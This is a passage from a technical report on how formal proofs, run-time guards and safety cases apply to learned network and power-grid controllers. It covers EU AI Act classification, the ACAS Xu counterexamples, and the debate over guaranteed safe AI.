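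This design works best where stopping is safe, so power-grid relays are a harder case. If a relay doesn't receive a message about a faulty line, leaving the line connected can damage equipment, but disconnecting healthy lines as a precaution can cause a blackout. The safety argument would then include a guarantee about network delay, and the engineers would need evidence about any learned controller that affects the delay.

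### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes additional duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes these components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include the fire alarm controls in a cloud computing centre, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

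A learned radio scheduler doesn't fit this description well, because a base station can't serve its phones without some kind of scheduler. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the legal definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

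The amendment also excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency and similar purposes unrelated to safety. However, a further paragraph overrides this exclusion if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, so an operator can't exclude a controller just by calling it an optimiser.

#### Congestion controllers and radio schedulers

The most detailed interpretation so far is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, two months before the amendment became law. It covers public communications networks, cloud services and data centres, but only if a member state has officially identified the operator as a critical entity. AI that optimises a network or predicts its load falls outside the high-risk category because the Commission considers it to have no direct safety function.

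On that reading, an ordinary congestion controller or radio scheduler is not high-risk. Emergency calls make this less certain. The amended definition includes components whose failure endangers people, and someone could die if a faulty scheduler left an emergency call without radio capacity.

The European Commission's examples support both sides. Its draft classifies a traffic control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could block ambulances. That system decides which road users go first, much as a scheduler decides which phones do. But the Commission places forecasts of electricity grid imbalances outside the category, even though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability, because it considers the link between the forecast and any harm too indirect.

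The draft also considers backup systems. A phone can often place an emergency call through another operator's network if its own is unavailable, so one faulty scheduler is less likely to cause harm. However, the phone may not switch networks if the scheduler still broadcasts a strong signal but fails to carry calls.

The table gives the most likely classification of several components, assuming that a critical entity uses them.

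| Learned component | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| congestion controller for file transfers | not high-risk | it optimises performance |
| scheduler in a public mobile network | probably not high-risk | any danger is indirect, and backups exist |
| scheduler in a dedicated network for emergency services | uncertain | a failure could endanger people more directly |
| fire alarm control in a data centre | high-risk | its purpose is to protect people and equipment |

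A learned run-time guard meant to prevent harm to people could come closer to meeting the definition than the controller it supervises. A guard made only of hand-written rules might not count as an AI system.

The uncertainty may last for some time. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Suppliers may meet the high-risk requirements anyway, because a critical operator can demand this in a contract without revealing that it is critical.

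#### The route through product law

A learned component is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as radio equipment, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment under its own rules. The amendment excludes products that need this assessment only because of risks, such as radio interference, that don't affect health and safety. A base station's scheduler will therefore often not be high-risk on this ground either.

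The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to products covered by rail and aviation rules, but lawmakers must take them into account when they write new rules for those industries. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to these requirements. The amendment extends this duty to more parts of aviation law.

#### Dates and duties

The EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator who retrains a controller every night would need to know whether new weights count as a significant change. The Act lets developers of systems that keep learning specify some changes in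 advance, which then don't require a new assessment.

The Act requires developers of a high-risk system to manage its risks, document it, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. The Act doesn't require formal proof. A proof can support the claim of robustness, but developers must still test the system. A run-time guard fits the Act's wording more closely than a proof does, because the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

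Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the technical details. If a developer follows one, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. The others had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Until a standard on robustness appears, developers can't know whether an assessor will accept a solver's answer, or what evidence about the encoder and running code must accompany it.

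### Guidance for operators

Operational technology is equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as those in a power station or water plant. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it for the task, test it before use, and keep people responsible for safety. It also advises them to monitor the system and be able to fall back to a safe mode of operation.

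The guidance is voluntary, and formal proof is not among its recommendations. It mainly covers checks and fallbacks for a running system. For a fast network controller, human responsibility has to mean setting its limits, watching for repeated violations and deciding when to return to the learned controller after a fallback. The guidance is better suited to a private network carrying substation commands than to an ordinary mobile network, where few connections control physical equipment.

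Telecoms law regulates results more than the methods operators use to achieve them. Article 108 of the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, requires member states to ensure that voice providers take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. This duty applies whether a scheduler is hand-written or learned, and whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive also requires important network operators to manage security risks and plan for failures, but neither directive mentions formal proof.

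Technical standards for mobile networks also leave much of the choice to operators, including how quickly to switch to a fallback. An operator who wants to guarantee capacity for emergency calls must therefore choose the limit, the measurements and the maximum delay before fallback. A proof could show that the scheduler or its guard always reserves that capacity under the stated conditions, and live tests could check that phones receive it.

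## What a proof can contribute to a safety case

No law or standard covered so far requires a proof about a learned controller, but an operator may still have to convince an assessor that the whole system is safe, usually with a safety case. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a safety case as a justification of a system's safety "for a given application in a defined operating environment".

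A safety case argues for a top claim by dividing it into smaller claims until engineers can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test report, a measurement or a proof. Any assumption in the argument becomes a side-claim that needs its own support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods as one of several types of evidence. It also distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints. Proofs about network controllers support claims of the second kind.

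### A case for the toy controller

Suppose an operator runs the toy congestion controller on a private network and has to limit how long a sender can overload a link. The top claim is that a sender starting at up to three times the link's capacity comes down to twice the capacity within 24 decisions. It rests on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: coming down to twice capacity in this time prevents the harm | engineers' judgement | at that rate, the link still drops half of all packets |
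| Encoder: it computes the sending ratio and latency gradient correctly | software proof, replayed traffic | faulty packet counters, rare cases missing from the recordings |
| Neural network: its output is −0.7 or lower under heavy loss and steady delay | a solver's UNSAT answer with a checked certificate | a wrongly written query |
| Network conditions: one sender, constant capacity, very shallow buffer | equipment settings, measurements, monitoring | changes since the last measurement |
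| Code: it applies the rate rule correctly and its output stays close to the model's | software proof, bound on rounding error, fingerprint of the weights file | compiler or hardware faults |
| Guard: it cuts the rate whenever at least half the packets are missing | one-line proof, tests with deliberate faults | faulty packet counters |

The top claim determines how closely the running code must match the model. Reaching twice capacity in 24 decisions requires every output to be about −0.682 or lower, so the running code's output may exceed the model's by at most 0.018. The toy controller's rounding errors are smaller than that in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

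A neural network verifier can settle only the claim about the neural network. Engineers can prove much of the encoder, code and guard with other tools, but no proof can show that the packet counters work or that nobody has installed a deeper buffer. Evidence about network conditions is also usually a frequency rather than a yes-or-no answer. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that existing assurance cases for numerical targets rely mainly on statistical testing, and proposes an argument that also uses operational data.

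The requirement is the weakest part of this case. If the operator's real aim is to get alarm messages through, halving the packet flow won't achieve it, even if every other claim is true. The operator would need a stricter requirement or a separate queue for alarms.

Whatever the neural network does, the guard brings the sender's rate down to twice capacity within 163 decisions, using its own packet counts. If the operator can accept 163 decisions instead of 24, the safety case no longer needs the claims about the encoder and the neural network. The proof about the neural network then supports only the performance claim that the sender normally slows down sooner.

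But the guard can't make up for a false claim about network conditions. Its limit of 163 decisions rests on the same assumptions as the limit of 24, and a deep buffer invalidates both limits. If the guard and the encoder also shared a packet counter, one fault could give both of them wrong counts.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first calculated its advice as a large table. Researchers then proposed replacing the table with 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each, which take up about a thousandth of the space. The networks use the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five instructions, such as a strong left turn or no turn.

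In 2017, researchers used Reluplex, the solver that later developed into Marabou, to prove properties of individual decisions by these networks. One property is that the system commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The networks have been a standard test for verifiers since.

Commanding a turn doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, so Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every instruction instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then worked backwards in one-second steps from every possible near-collision to see whether an encounter starting outside the system's range could lead to it.

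The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original system, without the rounding, and it failed too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the instruction switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. If the jump caused the failure, as Bak and Tran suspect, the problem came from the way the encoder represented angles.

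One proof established safety for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, the proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. The original system had another failure at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed that failure. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the vertical gap was closing, and only about seven ended in a near-collision. In all of these near-collisions, the protected aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less.

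In a safety case, the 2017 proofs would support claims about the neural networks. Those proofs can be correct even though Bak and Tran's counterexamples refute the claim that the prototype prevents collisions. The counterexamples concern an early prototype, so they don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

Bak and Tran's method also avoids the floating-point problems described earlier, because it runs the networks on every rounded input. The results hold on the aircraft if its computer gives the same outputs. The method works for systems with few inputs, such as the toy controller, but Aurora's thirty inputs would produce far too many combinations to run.

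### Neural networks in power-grid operation

Grid operators must repeatedly decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any lines. This problem is called optimal power flow. Neural networks can approximate the answer much faster than conventional solvers can compute it, but the settings they produce may break the grid's limits.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) used mixed-integer programming to find the worst violations these neural networks could cause. They tested grids with up to 300 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each load could vary independently from 60 to 100 percent of its maximum. The table compares the worst line overload in 100,000 sampled cases with the exact worst case, averaged over five trained neural networks per grid.

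| Grid | Worst overload in the samples | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 162 buses | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW |
| 300 buses | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

Across all the grids, and including violations of generator limits, the exact worst-case violation was on average 6.7 times as large as the worst one found by sampling. For the 57-bus grid, the exact worst-case line overload of zero proves that no permitted combination of loads overloads a line.

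The worst cases occurred at the edges of the load range. On three grids, narrowing the range by 8 percentage points at each end reduced every worst-case figure by more than 80 percent. An operator can therefore train a neural network on a wider range of loads than it will face in use. The results assume that the grid's layout stays fixed, so they don't apply when a line fails and the remaining lines have to carry its power.

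Venzke and colleagues used a simplified model that treats voltages as constant. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the full nonlinear equations and grids of up to 793 buses. Using a form of certified training, they proved that the predicted line flows for the 57-bus grid never exceed their limits.

On the 793-bus grid, the training reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage. The largest violation in the test set was 0.05, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. A violation of 0.35 would be unacceptable on a real grid, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the bound may need to be lower. Their claim to have verified all operational constraints means that they obtained a bound for each one, not that the neural network always satisfies them.

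Even these bounds apply only to predicted voltages. On the 793-bus grid, the predictions match the active power demand at individual loads to only about 85 percent on average. The voltages on the real grid would therefore differ from the predicted ones, and the bounds don't cover that difference.

A simple guard can correct some of the remaining violations. As Giraud and colleagues note, an operator can clamp a generator's setting to its limits but can't directly set line flows and voltages across the grid. Similarly, a guard can limit a congestion controller's sending rate, but the queueing delay also depends on the link and on other senders.

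### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

The aircraft and power-grid studies could start from well-established equations. Researchers disagree about how much of the world they can model well enough for this kind of proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees for AI systems built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification within the model. For a network controller, these correspond to the environment model, the requirement and the verifier.

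Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence for critical systems. Testers can miss a failure that an attacker later finds, and test results may no longer apply when conditions change. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, then have more accidents once human drivers learn to drive aggressively around it. They compare the current situation with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but failure rates fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers developed better theory.

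Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which has no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and so needs no model. The proof that the toy neural network slows the sender under heavy loss would fit level 5, since it holds whatever the link does. But they point out that a proof without a world model can relate inputs only to outputs, not to outcomes. To show that the toy sender reaches twice capacity, engineers need a model of the link.

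#### The critics' objections

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs of this kind apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from one of the position paper's co-authors, quotes several of his arguments. One is that engineers formally verified the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone can collect enough data about the starting state of a complex system, and he expects guarantees over short periods at most.

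In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work. He thinks some of the proposed biological models are far beyond current science.

#### The replies

In a reply, co-author Martinez Suñe accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model has to be sound, not exact. For example, a model can give a correct upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting its value. A run-time monitor can then compare the real system with the model and switch to a backup controller if they don't match. Even a guarantee that covers a short period is then useful, provided it shows that the backup can still take over when the period ends. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can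 include probabilities of harm.

A proof's guarantee is conditional, so run-time monitoring is still useful alongside it. The toy controller's proof assumes constant capacity, for example, and a monitor can detect when that assumption has failed. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooks this in arguing that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The critic supports monitoring, but called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible.

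Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the model's reliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001, the toy controller's 24-decision guarantee would hold with a probability of at least 99.76 percent. But for the millions of decisions a fast controller makes in a day, the formula gives a lower bound of practically zero. The formula can therefore support short guarantees that start afresh, but not a claim about a whole day. The value of ε also has to come from measurements, which again raises the question of whether past conditions represent future ones.

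Another of their arguments is less convincing for network controllers. They reason that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But Sage learned its behaviour from recordings, and a controller trained that way can be useful without providing a model to verify it against.

#### Developments since the exchange

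Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with modelling and specification. AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, which makes the verifier's part of the work easier. Better proof-writing doesn't help an operator determine how deep a buffer is or whether a requirement is worth proving.

Newer research focuses on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by simplifying the models. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that errors in observation, memory, planning or control can lead to unsafe decisions even when a world model predicts accurately.

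The British research agency ARIA has funded an attempt to put the approach into practice through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which sought teams to develop applications in areas including energy and telecommunication networks. ARIA later moved away from its original plan for the machine-learning part, expanded the work on modelling and proof tools, and shifted the main focus of its applications to cybersecurity. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* still includes grid balancing among the intended uses. Longterm Wiki, an automatically checked database, lists an active ARIA grant to Net AI for saving energy in mobile radio networks.

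### Engineered links and unpredictable traffic

The co-author replies that guaranteed safe AI is best suited to areas, such as electrical grids, that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Communication networks have features of both kinds of problem.

Network equipment is well suited to formal proof. Engineers choose the link speeds, buffer sizes and scheduling rules, and they can calculate a queue's backlog by counting the packets that arrive and leave. Dickson's objection about starting data is weaker here, because a switch can count the packets in its own queues. He also asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one described in a proof. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication, which could confirm that a controller has loaded the verified weights. Engineers would still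 have to check the encoder and packet counters.

Traffic is much harder to model because it depends on people and on other programs. Demand from thousands of users may average out on an ordinary day, but not when an emergency makes them all call at once. But if the network's operator can enforce a limit on traffic, as on a private network for power substations, the proof doesn't have to rely on a prediction of demand. The certified operator described earlier can keep the backlog within its limit, as long as the equipment works as specified. Dalrymple and colleagues have the stronger case for this kind of claim.

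The public internet has no such limits. The CCAC path model shows that useful sound approximations are possible for some internet paths, but it leaves out conditions that real paths can have. A CCAC proof therefore can't guarantee that every user gets a usable connection, which is close to Dickson's objection.

Mobile networks combine the two situations. A proof can cover the capacity a scheduler reserves for emergency calls, but radio signals depend on walls, weather and where the caller is standing. The operator also needs coverage measurements and test calls to claim that someone calling from a basement will get through.
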